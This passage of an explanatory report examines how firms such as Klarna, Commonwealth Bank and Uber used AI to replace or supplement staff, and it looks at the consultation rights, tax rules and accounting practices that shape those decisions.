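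Klarna's later quality figures provide less new evidence about the assistant than they seem to. In May 2025 a spokesperson told Customer Experience Dive that response times had improved by 82 percent since launch and that repeat issues were down 25 percent. Klarna had reported the same 25 percent drop at launch, along with a fall from eleven minutes to two, which is 82 percent, so the spokesperson was probably repeating the first month's results. In November 2025 Siemiatkowski cited a *net promoter score* of 73, which is the percentage of customers who would warmly recommend Klarna minus the percentage who are unhappy with it. That score covers the whole company, including its prices and app.

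### The admission of 2025

In February 2025 Siemiatkowski said AI could already do every job people do. Three months later he told Bloomberg that his cost-cutting had gone too far, in an interview The Star reprinted as *Klarna rethinks AI cost-cutting plan with call for real people* (2025). He said cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers to know they could always reach a human.

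This was at least partly a criticism of cheap human support, though most coverage treated it as an admission about the chatbot. Soon afterwards, Siemiatkowski complained that outsourced agents had traditionally had limited product knowledge and followed rigid templates, and said Klarna would now look for skilled agents who understood its products. He still thought AI often handled basic tasks, such as checking a payment's status, more efficiently than people, but that skilled agents left customers more satisfied when the problem was complex.

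The recruitment drive began with two people. They worked remotely and chose their own hours, in what Siemiatkowski called an "Uber type of setup". Pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. Klarna hoped to attract students, people in rural areas and its own enthusiastic customers, and eventually to have them replace the few thousand agents it still hired through suppliers. Apart from these freelancers, the hiring freeze stayed in place. A spokesperson told Ivanova that Klarna was still not replacing employees who left and was "very much still AI-first".

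Klarna said the assistant's workload kept growing, from the equivalent of 800 full-time jobs in May 2025 to 853 that November, when Siemiatkowski also claimed savings of $60 million, according to TickerTrends' *KLAR Q3 2025 Earnings Call Transcript* (2025). Klarna's customer base grew faster over those months, from 93 million to 114 million, so the assistant wasn't necessarily handling a larger share of inquiries. On the same call, he said hiring was not the right approach for now. By February 2026, he expected Klarna to have fewer than 2,000 employees by 2030, again without layoffs, Fortune (2026) reported.

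In June 2026 the assistant was still answering most basic questions, while a growing number of gig workers handled the complex ones, according to Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek newspaper's summary of a Guardian report. In November 2026 Klarna announced a separate AI assistant, which its *From returns to restaurant bookings* describes as a personal helper for shopping and errands, open only to a waiting list.

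### Whether this was a reversal

Klarna left the first two of a deployer's four decisions essentially unchanged. It still automated routine customer service, and the assistant still answered without anyone approving its replies.

There is little sign that Klarna changed the third decision, how much of the AI's output a person reviews. Siemiatkowski told investors in November 2025 that Klarna inspected 5,000 customer interactions in detail each week. He did not say how many were service chats, but even if all of them were, they would be about 1 percent of the assistant's weekly volume at launch. The promise of a human on request is a different safeguard from review, because the customer has to notice that something is wrong, and a customer who is wrongly told that she owes a late fee may just pay it.

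The real change came in the fourth decision, when Klarna began to replace suppliers' agents with its own freelancers. This changed the terms of human work more than the amount, and Klarna has not shown that the total number of human agents rose. Gig workers typically lack paid leave, overtime pay and other protections that full-time employees have, so customers can get better human help while the people providing it have less secure jobs.

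Siemiatkowski reversed his view of how much good human support was worth paying for. "Reversal" is too strong a word for the change in Klarna's customer service itself, and "rehiring" is wrong. Customers could already reach a person in 2024, and Orosz did so quickly when he tried.

The episode still gives some support to the claim that deployers decide what work AI takes over. Klarna put more emphasis on people while, by its own count, its AI was doing more work than before. A limit in OpenAI's models may explain why complex questions needed a person, but it doesn't explain why Klarna first paid as little as it could for that person's time and later chose to pay for skill. The support is modest because the freelance scheme started small and nearly all the evidence is Klarna's own figures.

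### What pushed Klarna to change

The usual explanation is customer dissatisfaction. Quartz's *Klarna credits AI for revenue boost as its growth surges* reports that this followed the move to the chatbot, along with a decline in service quality. Klarna's published scores never showed such a decline, so either it was lost in the averages or Siemiatkowski was relying on other information. He also cited the brand, which makes sense for a company that wanted people to trust it with their savings as well as their shopping.

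Klarna's planned share sale could have encouraged both its boasts of 2024 and its promises of 2025, though no one has shown that it caused either. Klarna had paused the sale in April 2025, a month before the interview, and completed it that September. A company about to face public investors has reason to repair a reputation for bad service. But the same investors liked low costs, and EMARKETER describes the original AI push as part of Klarna's cost-cutting ahead of the sale.

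Klarna also had a growing financial reason to keep its banking customers happy. In late 2025 it earned $107 in revenue from each customer who used its banking services, against $30 from the average customer. If one in five badly handled complaints makes a customer leave, each such complaint costs Klarna about $6 a year in revenue from an average customer and $21 from a banking customer. A human agent may therefore be worth paying for when a banking customer complains, even if the same agent would be too expensive for an average customer. *Klarna CEO says company will use humans to offer VIP customer service* (Davis, 2025) reports that Siemiatkowski was soon describing human support as a premium service. Correction by customers may thus protect profitable customers much better than the rest.

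### Customers who cannot leave

In terms of the review condition, a firm bears more of the loss from its mistakes when customers leave. Klarna's customers can leave easily, because they can pay the next bill with a card. Even so, about fifteen months passed between the assistant's launch and Siemiatkowski's admission.

If customers cannot leave, the $6 and the $21 both fall to zero. The firm may still worry about regulators or the press, but it loses no sales by answering badly. Siemiatkowski made a similar point about his competitors on the November 2025 call. He said that banks had kept customers on hold for 45 minutes and that established financial companies relied on high switching costs instead of good service. He predicted that AI agents would soon end this lock-in by moving people's data and preferences between providers. That would considerably increase the pressure on firms to serve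 customers well, but his company hopes to take those banks' customers, so he has an interest in the forecast.

A customer also has less power over Klarna once she owes it money. She can avoid Klarna next time, but she can't take a disputed late fee to another lender. By Fintech Takes' reading of the prospectus, the revenue category made up mainly of late fees accounted for about 12 percent of Klarna's 2024 revenue, or some $340 million. When an assistant wrongly upholds a fee, Klarna gets the money at once and loses the customer only later, if at all. A person claiming a state benefit has even less power to correct the service, since no other office can pay her.

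## Commonwealth Bank's 45 call-center jobs

In July 2025 Commonwealth Bank of Australia, the country's largest bank, announced that it would cut 45 customer-service jobs because an AI system had reduced the number of calls to staff. The staff said they were getting more calls, and within about a month the bank withdrew the cuts and apologized. The reversal began with employees, who had a union and a legal right to question management's reasons, whereas Klarna attributed its own change of course to poor customer service.

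### The claim about 2,000 calls

The system was a *voice bot*, software that talks with callers, and went live on the bank's enquiries line in June 2025. iTnews' *CBA AI 'voice bot' deployment linked to review of 45 roles* describes it as a screening tool that identified what callers wanted and passed them to a specialist where appropriate. The bank said automating simple queries would let its staff concentrate on complex ones.

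In its July press release, *CBA axes jobs for AI and offshoring*, the Finance Sector Union counted 90 planned job cuts and attributed 45 of them, all in the Direct Banking division, to the voice bot. The bank had about 2,400 contact-center staff, according to Information Age's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*, so the 45 jobs were less than 2 percent of the total.

The bank claimed that the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. Even if this was true, it seems far too few to make 45 people unnecessary. At 35 hours a week, 45 full-time employees work 1,575 hours, or 47 minutes for each of those calls. If a simple call takes six minutes, 2,000 calls take 200 hours, the work of about six people. Staff need time between calls, some of the 45 may have worked part-time, and the bank may have expected the bot to take over more calls later, but these factors would have to make a very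 large difference to close the gap.

The employees' evidence was informal. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on customer service job cuts, admits they got it wrong*, members told the union that calls were increasing, the bank was offering overtime, and team leaders had to answer phones. The members had an interest in saving their jobs, and one person answering calls can't see the total volume. But it is hard to see why the bank would pay for overtime if it had 45 more people than it needed.

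The bank reversed its decision in August after a three-week review, according to iTnews' *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot*. A spokesperson said the original assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" and that this error meant the roles were not redundant. The statement didn't mention call volumes, but the union says management admitted it hadn't properly considered that an increase in calls would continue for several months. The Nightly's *Commonwealth Bank backflips on decision to replace 45 call centre jobs*, citing the Australian Financial Review, also reports that the bank conceded calls had risen.

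If the union's account is right, the bank knew about the increase but expected it to pass. The bank had very little data to support that expectation, because the bot had been running for at most about eight weeks when it announced the cuts.

The 45 employees could stay, move to another job at the bank, or leave with a redundancy payment. Kathryn Sullivan, who had worked there for 25 years and helped test a chatbot's answers, chose not to return, according to ITPro's *Australia's biggest bank cut staff for AI, then it backtracked*. "Inadvertently, I was training a chatbot that took my job," she said. Nothing in the bank's statement suggested that it would withdraw the voice bot, so the bank seems to have changed only its decision about staff numbers.

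### How a bot can take calls while staff get busier

The union called the bank's claim an outright lie, but the bank and its employees could both have been reporting what they saw. If a bot takes 2,000 calls a week from staff while total weekly calls grow by more than 2,000, staff still have more calls to answer than before.

In a hypothetical example, a bank's call center gets 20,000 calls a week. Half are simple calls that take four minutes, and half are complex calls that take eight. The bank installs a bot that handles 2,000 simple calls a week. At the same time, calls of both kinds rise by 15 percent for an unrelated reason, such as a wave of scams.

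| | Before the bot | After, with the bot | After, if there were no bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple calls answered by staff | 10,000 | 9,500 | 11,500 |
| Complex calls answered by staff | 10,000 | 11,500 | 11,500 |
| Hours of work | 2,000 | 2,167 | 2,300 |
| Staff needed at 35 hours each | 57 | 62 | 66 |

The bot saves the work of about four people, but the call center needs five more people than before. A manager who looked only at the bot's logs and dismissed four people would be nine short. Simple calls are also the quickest, so a bot that takes 10 percent of the original calls saves less than 7 percent of the original hours.

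Even that estimate of the saving, based on the logs, can be too high. If the bot only identifies a caller's problem and transfers the call, a specialist still has to solve it. If the bot gives a wrong answer, the caller may call again. If a quarter of its 2,000 callers called back with problems that now took eight minutes each to resolve, half of the hours saved would be lost.

The number of calls a bot handles helps a bank judge whether the bot was worth buying. To decide how many people to employ, the bank needs to know how many hours of work remain for them and whether that number will stay about the same.

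### What "redundant" means in Australian law

Under Australia's Fair Work Act, a dismissal is a *genuine redundancy* if it meets three conditions. The employer must no longer need anyone to do the job because of changes in its operational requirements. It must have consulted as required by any collective agreement or industry-wide award that covers the job. And it must have had no reasonable way to redeploy the employee.

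The Fair Work Commission is the national tribunal for workplace disputes. In a case summarized by the Fair Work Commission (2025), an employee lost their job when the company went into administration, and the tribunal found that, given its finances, the company no longer needed anyone to do the job. The test concerns the job, not how well the employee performed it.

Commonwealth Bank's redundancies could have been lawful even though call volumes were rising, because an employer can abolish a job and divide its duties among the remaining staff. But the bank said it was cutting the jobs because there was less work, and the overtime suggested otherwise. The bank also told iTnews that it had about 220 open frontline roles in retail banking, so it would have struggled to argue that it could not redeploy 45 people.

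Employees can usually raise these points only after losing their jobs, in a claim for unfair dismissal. The union could act earlier because the bank had an *enterprise agreement*, a Commission-approved collective agreement on pay and conditions. The law requires every such agreement to include a clause on consulting employees about major changes at work.

In a typical clause, which the Fair Work Commission published from another employer's agreement, the duty begins once the employer "has made a definite decision" to introduce a major change, such as new technology, that is likely to affect employees significantly. The employer must notify the employees, who can appoint a union to represent them. The model clause, which the law supplies as a default, also requires the employer to give them relevant information in writing, including the expected effects, and to genuinely consider their response.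 The employer may withhold confidential or commercially sensitive information.

These duties gave the union a way to contest the figure of 2,000. Employees can't respond properly to job cuts justified by a fall in calls unless they see evidence of the fall. In *We’re disputing CBA’s anti-jobs agenda in Fair Work*, the Finance Sector Union complained that the bank had not supplied any, and that it would not hand over its health and safety risk assessment or explain how it had chosen which roles to cut.

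The bank withdrew the cuts before the hearing scheduled for August 25, so the Commission never ruled on the call figures or on whether the bank had consulted properly.

### What consultation can and can't do

In similar disputes, unions have mostly won information and time, and none of the three outcomes described here obliged the employer to keep anyone. *National Tertiary Education Industry Union v The Australian National University* (McKinnon, 2025) records a settlement reached thirteen days after the union applied, in which the university agreed to give staff more information in writing. After another dispute with the Finance Sector Union, over technology jobs, Commonwealth Bank had to explain in writing how the jobs it was cutting differed from those it was advertising in India (Finance Sector Union, *CBA must explain itself on offshoring*). At Bendigo Bank, where a restructure affected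 637 jobs and would cut 145, the union won a deadline for answers and a longer consultation period (Finance Sector Union, *Our dispute against Bendigo Bank*).

Consultation probably achieved more for the 45 call-center workers because the bank had made a specific factual claim, which they could check against the calls they were answering. Most reasons for job cuts are harder for employees to check. An engineer who is told that the bank is consolidating functions, for example, has no similar evidence to compare with that explanation.

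It is unclear how much difference the dispute made. The bank was already paying for overtime, and without the dispute it might have discovered its mistake a few months later and hired new people, but by then the 45 workers would have left, taking their experience with them. The publicity may have mattered as much as the tribunal, since the national press was covering the bank's replacement of people with AI.

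The case still supports part of the claim that deployers decide what work AI takes over. The voice bot probably didn't get much worse between July and August, so a change in its abilities doesn't explain why the bank first wanted to cut 45 jobs and then kept them. The bank made both decisions, the second under pressure directed at it rather than at the bot's developer.

### The cuts of 2026

The bank went on to cut other jobs after the reversal. In February 2026 it announced about 300 cuts, along with a A$90 million program to train employees in AI skills. In April it announced about 120 more, and the union said automation had affected six of those, according to The Business Times' *Australia’s biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push*. In July it planned to cut 176 technology and engineering jobs and around 100 others, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank cuts more tech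 jobs*. A later round covered another 172 technology jobs, and 232 more employees were due to be redeployed.

The union put the year's job cuts at more than 1,000, according to Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank tech staff hit by fresh job cuts*. The announced rounds add up to about 870, or about 1,100 with the 232 redeployments, so the union may have counted people who were changing jobs within the bank. The bank said more than 500 people whose roles it had cut that year had moved into other roles. For comparison, the bank has about 49,000 staff.

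It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. The bank has denied that its growing use of AI directly caused its technology cuts, while the union says managers privately gave "workflow automation" as one reason among several. The union also suspects offshoring. The bank's Indian subsidiary grew from about 3,000 employees in 2022 to about 7,000 by mid-2025, while its full-time Australian workforce stayed near 37,000. The bank says the jobs it advertised in India are unrelated to the Australian cuts.

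The bank's public explanations have become harder to test. In April a spokesperson said that roles were shifting as programs finished and work became simpler, which employees can't refute by counting calls. Any employer that followed the 2025 case could conclude that vaguer explanations are harder to disprove, though there is no evidence that the bank changed its language for that reason.

The union sought stronger rights in the next enterprise agreement, including a ban on forced redundancies caused by AI, consultation before the bank reaches a definite decision, and the right to take every matter in the agreement to the Commission for a binding ruling. The in-principle deal creates an AI committee and adds a provision on workforce change and retraining, according to the Finance Sector Union's *Commonwealth Bank Enterprise Agreement 2026*. The union's summary of the deal doesn't list a ban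 on AI redundancies. Employees were due to vote on the deal between November 12 and 17, 2026. The old agreement nominally expired in June but still applies until a new one takes effect, according to FairWork Mate's *Commonwealth Bank Enterprise Agreement 2023*.

National Australia Bank (NAB), a rival bank where the same union represents staff, is cutting 2,500 employees. Information Age's *NAB cutting 2,500 staff amid 'rapid technological change'* (2026) reports that most of them will leave before Christmas.

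### Works councils in Germany

German employees can have a say before their employer adopts AI. Under the Works Constitution Act, they can elect a *works council* to represent them. An employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee makes a binding decision. The employer must also tell the council in good time about plans to use AI, and the council can have an expert assess the system at the employer's expense. These rights go well beyond the EU AI Act's duty to inform workers about certain AI systems.

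A voice bot could easily fall under the monitoring rule, because software that routes calls often records who answers them and how long they last. A works council could then delay the launch until the employer agreed to conditions, such as publishing weekly call volumes or making no redundancies in the first year. At Commonwealth Bank, the bot had been running for weeks before the union heard about the job cuts.

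Even so, a German works council cannot veto job cuts. An employer planning large cuts has to negotiate with the council, which can usually force it to pay compensation under a *social plan*, but the employer can then go ahead. The council is strongest when it bargains over jobs while the employer still needs its consent for the software.

### How common reversals are

The examples that news reports often grouped with Commonwealth Bank's reversal are weaker evidence of a trend than they look. Information Age wrote that Klarna and IBM had both rehired staff after replacing them with AI, but Klarna recruited freelancers and did not take former employees back. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told the Wall Street Journal in 2025 that AI had taken over the work of a couple of hundred people in human resources and that the company had hired more programmers and salespeople. Those are different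 jobs and probably went to different people. Accounts of rehiring also cite 350 engineers at Ford, but not all of them had lost jobs because of AI.

Surveys should give a better idea of how often employers regret replacing staff with AI, but the percentages are easy to misread. ITPro reports that a third of technology leaders in Britain admit having cut staff in favor of AI and regretting it, and that 55 percent of those who cut staff say they acted too hastily. If the third includes everyone who cut staff, about 18 percent of all the leaders regret it. If it includes only those who regret the cuts, about 60 percent of all the leaders must have cut staff.

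A 2025 survey by Orgvue, a company that sells workforce-planning software, had a clearer denominator. Of more than 1,000 senior business leaders, 39 percent said they had made employees redundant because of AI. Of those, 55 percent, or about 21 percent of all the leaders, thought they had made wrong decisions about the redundancies. But a leader may regret cutting the wrong people, or cutting them too early, and still never hire anyone back.

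Another widely repeated number comes from a forecast by the research firm Gartner, which predicted that by 2027, half of the organizations expecting to reduce their customer-service workforce significantly would abandon those plans. ITPro cites this May 2025 research as showing that half of companies intended to give up on replacing support staff with AI by 2027. A company that abandons such a plan may never have dismissed anyone, so even if the prediction comes true, it won't show how many companies rehired staff.

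The businesses that publish such numbers often stand to gain from them. Orgvue sells help with planning staff changes, so evidence that companies plan them badly is good advertising. Staffing agencies benefit if employers believe they will soon need people again. Their surveys may still be accurate, but these interests are a reason to look closely at how they worded their questions and whom they asked.

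Among employers overall, reversals are probably rare because AI-related job cuts are still rare. In US Census Bureau figures reported by Tabarrok, only 2.0 percent of firms said AI had reduced their headcount over six months. If 55 percent of those firms regretted the cuts, as in Orgvue's survey, they would make up about 1 percent of all firms. Orgvue surveyed leaders of medium-sized and large organizations and didn't limit its question to the past six months, which may explain some of the difference between its 39 percent and the Census Bureau's 2 percent. Neither source reports how many firms restored the jobs they had cut.

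## How US tax law and company accounts favor automation

Commonwealth Bank's voice bot probably saved the work of only about six people, even by the bank's own figures. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo use the term *so-so automation* for technology that displaces workers while raising productivity only slightly, and automated phone service is one of their standard examples. Because a firm gains so little from such technology, a small tax or accounting advantage can determine whether the firm adopts it.

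### Why small gains leave workers worse off

Automation has two opposing effects on the demand for labor, according to NBER's *New Insights on Past and Present Impacts of Automation*. The *displacement effect* reduces demand because machines take over tasks from people. The *productivity effect* increases it because cheaper production lets firms sell more and hire people for the remaining tasks or for new ones. When the displacement effect is larger, demand for labor falls, which puts downward pressure on wages.

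Suppose an airline pays 20 people $50,000 each to answer its phones, or $1 million a year. One automated system could replace them all for $950,000 a year, and a much better one could do it for $200,000. Either way, 20 people lose their jobs. The first system saves the airline $50,000, enough to pay one new employee. The second saves $800,000, enough for sixteen, and the airline may need more staff still if it cuts fares and attracts many new passengers. (The example leaves out the people who build and run the systems.)

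Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore worry more about mediocre technologies than brilliant ones, according to Quartz's *So-so innovation is the problem for workers, not AI*. In Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, Acemoglu says that mediocre technologies cut a firm's costs slightly but give it no reason to hire more people or raise pay. The comparison assumes that both kinds of technology displace the same number of workers. A brilliant system that could also do the work of the airline's planners and accountants might well be worse for them than a bad phone menu. In a later survey of the research, Restrepo found wide support for the displacement effect, though he called that support qualitative.

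### Taxes on labor and on machines

Taxes matter most for tasks that people and machines can do at nearly the same cost. If a person does a task for $100 before tax and a machine does it for $103, the person is cheaper. But if taxes add $10 to the cost of the person and $2 to the cost of the machine, the firm saves $5 by choosing the machine. The task then uses $3 more of the economy's resources than it had to, and a worker loses a job.

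Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated the size of the tax difference in the United States. They calculated *effective tax rates*, which combine all the taxes on an activity, after deductions, into one percentage. For labor, they counted the 15.3 percent payroll tax, an average income tax of about 10 percent, and a small loss on benefits such as health insurance, which workers value at only about 65 cents per dollar the employer spends. This came to 25.5 percent of total pay, or 33.5 percent including the public benefits that people lose by working.

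The effective tax rate on equipment and software was about 20 percent in 2000, 10 percent in the 2010s and 5 percent after a 2017 tax law. This rate compares the return an investment has to earn before tax with the return its investors keep. About half of the fall from 20 to 10 percent came from more generous *depreciation allowances*, the rules on how quickly a firm may deduct the cost of what it buys.

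The gap between the 25.5 percent tax rate on labor and the 10 percent rate on capital makes less difference in practice than it appears to, because the capital rate applies only to the return left after wear and tear, while the labor rate applies to everything a worker earns. With an after-tax return of 4 percent and the study's depreciation rate of 13.9 percent, a $100,000 machine costs its owner about $18,300 a year. Taxing its return at 25.5 percent instead of 10 would raise that by 5 percent, to $19,300. For software, which loses its value faster, the increase would be about 3 percent.

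Acemoglu and colleagues recommend taxing capital more than labor. They put the best rates at 26.65 percent for capital and 18.22 percent for labor, because they think employment would be too low even without taxes. Part of their evidence is that people who lose their jobs typically earn 5 to 25 percent less in the long run. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the argument about self-checkout leaves out the other productive work cashiers could do once freed from the checkout. Many will find other work, but the evidence on earnings suggests it will probably pay less on average.

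In a model that Acemoglu and colleagues fitted to the US economy, moving from the tax rates of the 2010s to the recommended ones raises employment by 4.02 percent and reduces the range of automated tasks by 4.1 percent, with no change in government revenue. Most of the incentive to automate probably comes from the tax on labor. At the same take-home pay, the lower labor rate would make a $100,000 job about $9,000 cheaper. Nobody has tried such a reform, and the gains fell by about half when the researchers assumed that capital markets were as distorted as the labor market.

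### The tax law of 2025

The 2017 law let firms deduct the full cost of most equipment in the year they bought it, but the deductible share fell in steps after 2022. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which President Trump signed in July 2025, permanently restored the full immediate deduction for equipment acquired after January 19 of that year.

This strengthens a disputed part of the 2020 study. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated higher effective taxes on capital, partly because it left out temporary write-offs that Congress might not extend, but that reason no longer applies.

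The 2025 law also changed how firms deduct the cost of developing software. Starting in 2022, firms had to spread the cost of domestic development over five years. They can now deduct it immediately again, but they must still spread the cost of foreign development over fifteen years. The change benefits firms that build their own automation software, but much of the cost of developing software is programmers' pay. The law therefore also makes American programmers cheaper to employ, so this provision is hard to call a bias against labor.

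### A job, a machine and a subscription

Many deployers pay a supplier for AI per user or per use instead of buying it as equipment. They deduct the bill as an ordinary business expense, just as they deduct wages.

A corporation that pays the 21 percent federal tax on its profits can spend $100,000 on an employee's salary, equipment or AI subscriptions. For the employee, it also pays 7.65 percent of the salary in payroll tax, which is the employer's half, and an assumed $20,000 in benefits. The third row of the table shows equipment whose cost the firm must deduct in five equal yearly parts, starting immediately, assuming a 6 percent interest rate.

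| What the firm buys | Full price | Tax saved by deducting it | Cost after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee with a $100,000 salary | $127,650 | $26,810 | $100,840 |
| Equipment, deducted at once | $100,000 | $21,000 | $79,000 |
| Equipment, deducted over five years | $100,000 | $18,750 | $81,250 |
| AI subscriptions | $100,000 | $21,000 | $79,000 |

After tax, the employee costs about $21,800 more than the subscriptions. Payroll tax accounts for about $6,000 of this, benefits for $15,800, and depreciation for none. Even for equipment, an immediate write-off is worth only about $2,250 more than a five-year one, well under half the payroll tax.

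Benefits are a form of pay, and a firm that offered none would probably have to pay higher salaries, so the payroll tax is the only real tax difference for the employer. Employees also pay income tax and their own half of the payroll tax, which may lead them to ask for higher pay.

The write-off could still lower the prices subscribers pay, because AI suppliers buy large amounts of computing equipment. If equipment made up half of a supplier's costs and the supplier passed on the whole benefit, its prices would fall by a little over 1 percent.

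Some deployers get nothing from deductions. A charitable hospital pays no income tax on its main activities, but it pays payroll tax on its staff, so it saves that tax when it replaces a clerk with software. Payroll tax also affects the review condition, because it raises the cost of the boiler company's $2 check by about 15 cents. That would change the company's decision only if the check saved it between $2.00 and $2.15.

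### How strongly firms respond

Many economists think governments should tax capital lightly. BloombergQuint's *To Protect Good Jobs, End Tax Breaks for Job-Killing Technology* summarizes their standard argument that investors react to taxes much more strongly than workers do, so high taxes on capital reduce investment and make the whole economy less productive, which eventually hurts wages too. The think tank ITIF applies this view to an MIT report on taxes and automation in *How MIT’s “Work of the Future” Project Gets It Wrong* (2020). It disputes the report's comparison of tax rates and expects higher taxes on machinery to lower wage growth significantly.

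Acemoglu and colleagues think capital and labor respond about equally to taxes. In their model, a 1 percent rise in the share of income that people keep after tax increases the supply of labor by 0.7 percent and of capital by 0.65 percent. They based the capital figure on tax changes in places such as Denmark, the Netherlands and Catalonia. Lawrence Katz, a labor economist at Harvard, objected in a comment published with the paper that money moves easily between countries, so the same rise in the US could increase the supply of capital by more than 1 percent. Acemoglu and colleagues find that the system still overtaxes labor if the increase in capital is 1 percent. Katz also doubted the labor figure, and pointed out that workers have lost bargaining power, which may have made the labor market less distorted than the model assumes.

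Some evidence suggests that write-offs increase employment rather than reduce it. A study by Garrett, Ohrn and Suárez Serrato, cited by Acemoglu and colleagues, compared US counties that benefited more and less from accelerated write-offs. In the counties that benefited more, investment rose by 3.3 percent and employment by 2 percent, while wages did not change. Some of those jobs may have moved from other counties. But in Acemoglu and colleagues' own model, the capital tax cuts between 2000 and the mid-2010s also raised employment, by about 1 percent. They object that this cost the government $162,851 per job, while a labor tax cut with the same total cost would have created jobs for $45,954 each.

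Estimates of how firms react to investment taxes vary widely. Acemoglu and colleagues report that when the share of returns a firm keeps rises by 1 percent, investment typically rises by 0.5 to 1 percent, and by about 1.5 percent in one later study. Cutting the effective tax rate from 20 to 10 percent raises the share kept by 12.5 percent, so investment would rise by roughly 6 to 19 percent, which is substantial. But that investment includes delivery vans as well as robots, and the estimates don't cover AI subscriptions.

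When a firm buys AI by subscription, the payroll tax can change its decision only if a person and the AI cost nearly the same. If AI can do a $100,000 job for $30,000, no payroll tax cut will save the job. If the AI costs $105,000, including paying someone to check the results, the tax matters because it raises the employee's cost from $100,000 to $107,650 before benefits. This may overstate the effect, since employers can recover some of the tax over time by paying lower wages.

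### Robot taxes

A *robot tax* is usually a charge on each machine a firm adopts. Acemoglu and colleagues propose a narrower *automation tax* that applies only to tasks in which people still have a clear advantage. With other taxes unchanged, they find that the best rate is 10.15 percent, so firms would automate a taxed task only if doing so cut its cost by more than that. Employment would rise by 1.14 percent and output would fall by only 0.1 percent, because automating the tasks that people would keep would have saved firms little.

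People often confuse a robot tax with a general tax on profits, which Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas found wouldn't change how much firms automate. A similar problem affects the argument in *The Turing Trap* (2022) against the gap between the top federal tax rates of 37 percent on wages and 20 percent on long-term capital gains. The gap favors investment over work in general, but it gives a manager little reason to replace a clerk with a software subscription, because shareholders pay the same 20 percent however the company earned its profits.

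The corporate tax rate has become a weak tool for discouraging automation because firms can deduct the whole price of a machine at once. The government in effect pays 21 percent of the price and then collects 21 percent of the earnings. Raising the rate to 35 percent would increase both shares equally, so a machine that was just worth buying would still be worth buying. If the firm also borrowed the money and deducted the interest, a higher rate could make the machine more attractive. To discourage automation through the corporate tax, a government would have to spread the deduction over more years. Acemoglu prefers to end special write-offs because this leaves "automation decisions in the private sector," as he told Brookings in an interview about his study with colleagues.

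Katz objects to an automation tax mainly because it would be hard to administer. Although a tax office can tell software from a building, it can't easily tell whether software helps workers or replaces them, and firms would relabel their purchases to avoid the tax. Linking the tax to whether a firm keeps its staff would also be unreliable, since firms gain and lose staff for many reasons besides automation.

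AI subscriptions make this problem worse, because an insurer can use the same subscription to help a claims clerk or to replace her. In the Census Bureau's survey, two-thirds of firms using AI used it only to help people with tasks, so a tax on every subscription would fall mostly on firms like these.

Katz also doubted that so-so automation is always bad for workers. A French study he cites found that automation increased employment in industries facing foreign competition, where firms that don't automate may lose their customers abroad. Self-driving trucks might look like so-so automation at first but later make long-distance transport cheap enough to create new markets. He preferred subsidizing the wages of at-risk workers or training them. For AI services, a wage subsidy seems much easier to run than an automation tax, because the government already has payroll records and wouldn't need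 to know what the software does.

### Savings and costs in company accounts

Firms sometimes automate so much that they reduce their own profits. In an MIT Sloan article, Acemoglu gives the example of Tesla's attempt to fully automate its California assembly plant. The attempt led to delays and malfunctions, which Elon Musk later admitted were the result of a mistake. Taxes are a poor explanation for an error that costs the firm so much, and the way companies budget may explain some such errors better.

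Joseph Fuller, a professor of management practice at Harvard Business School, says companies have traditionally paid for new technology by finding savings elsewhere, often by cutting staff (People Matters, 2026). He warns against funding AI the same way, because its value can depend on what employees know about the business. A company that cuts staff to pay for AI may lose the people who could have made it useful.

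Ordinary accounting makes the loss of an employee's experience hard to notice. A firm lists a machine as an asset on its balance sheet, but it doesn't list employees' experience, and it records training as an expense when it pays for it. If an employee with twenty years' experience leaves, the accounts show a lower wage bill and no corresponding loss.

In an invented example, the head of customer service at a furniture company replaces four people with AI:

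| Effect | Amount | Whose budget | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four salaries saved | +$240,000 | Customer service | At once |
| AI subscription | −$80,000 | IT | At once |
| Checking and correcting answers | −$70,000 | Complaints and legal | Over the year |
| Customers who leave | −$110,000 | Sales | Next year |

Even if everyone is honest and careful, the head of customer service can report a saving of $240,000 while the company loses $20,000. The sales department may never learn why those customers left.

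Some managers report discovering such costs late. In a survey of 2,000 hiring managers by the staffing company Robert Half, about 40 percent said AI could not replace institutional knowledge, and 38 percent said they had underestimated the need for human quality control (TechSpot, 2026). In another survey of employers who had brought jobs back, nearly a third said rehiring had cost more than the cuts had saved (The HR Digest, *A rehiring crisis has hit some businesses*).

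The cost of the AI itself can also get too little attention. Derler, of the workforce-data company Visier, says in Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) that many very senior executives haven't had time to look into what AI can do and what it will cost. According to an opinion article, Fortune's *The AI efficiency illusion* (2025), 6 percent of organizations recoup their AI investment within a year. An executive who needs to show a return sooner can do so by cutting the wage bill.

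However, managers often gain status and pay from running large teams, so they have reasons to resist cuts that appear to save money in the accounts. A finance department can also weaken the incentive to automate by charging the subscription and the extra checking to the manager who ordered the change. In the example, that would reduce the reported saving to $90,000, but that figure would still leave out the lost customers.

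### Uber's AI budget

Budgeting restrained the use of AI at Uber, the ride-hailing company. Its engineers began using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in December 2025. The share using it rose from 32 percent in February to 84 percent in March, according to El Destape's *Shock entre las empresas por los millones de dólares que Uber derrochó* (2026). An internal system rewarded engineers for using the most *tokens*, the small units of text by which suppliers measure and bill AI use. Within four months, Uber had spent its AI budget for all of 2026.

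Uber then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month for each AI coding tool, according to Outlook Business's *Uber Caps AI Tool Usage After Exhausting Yearly Budget* (2026). Its chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, said the company was "back to the drawing board."

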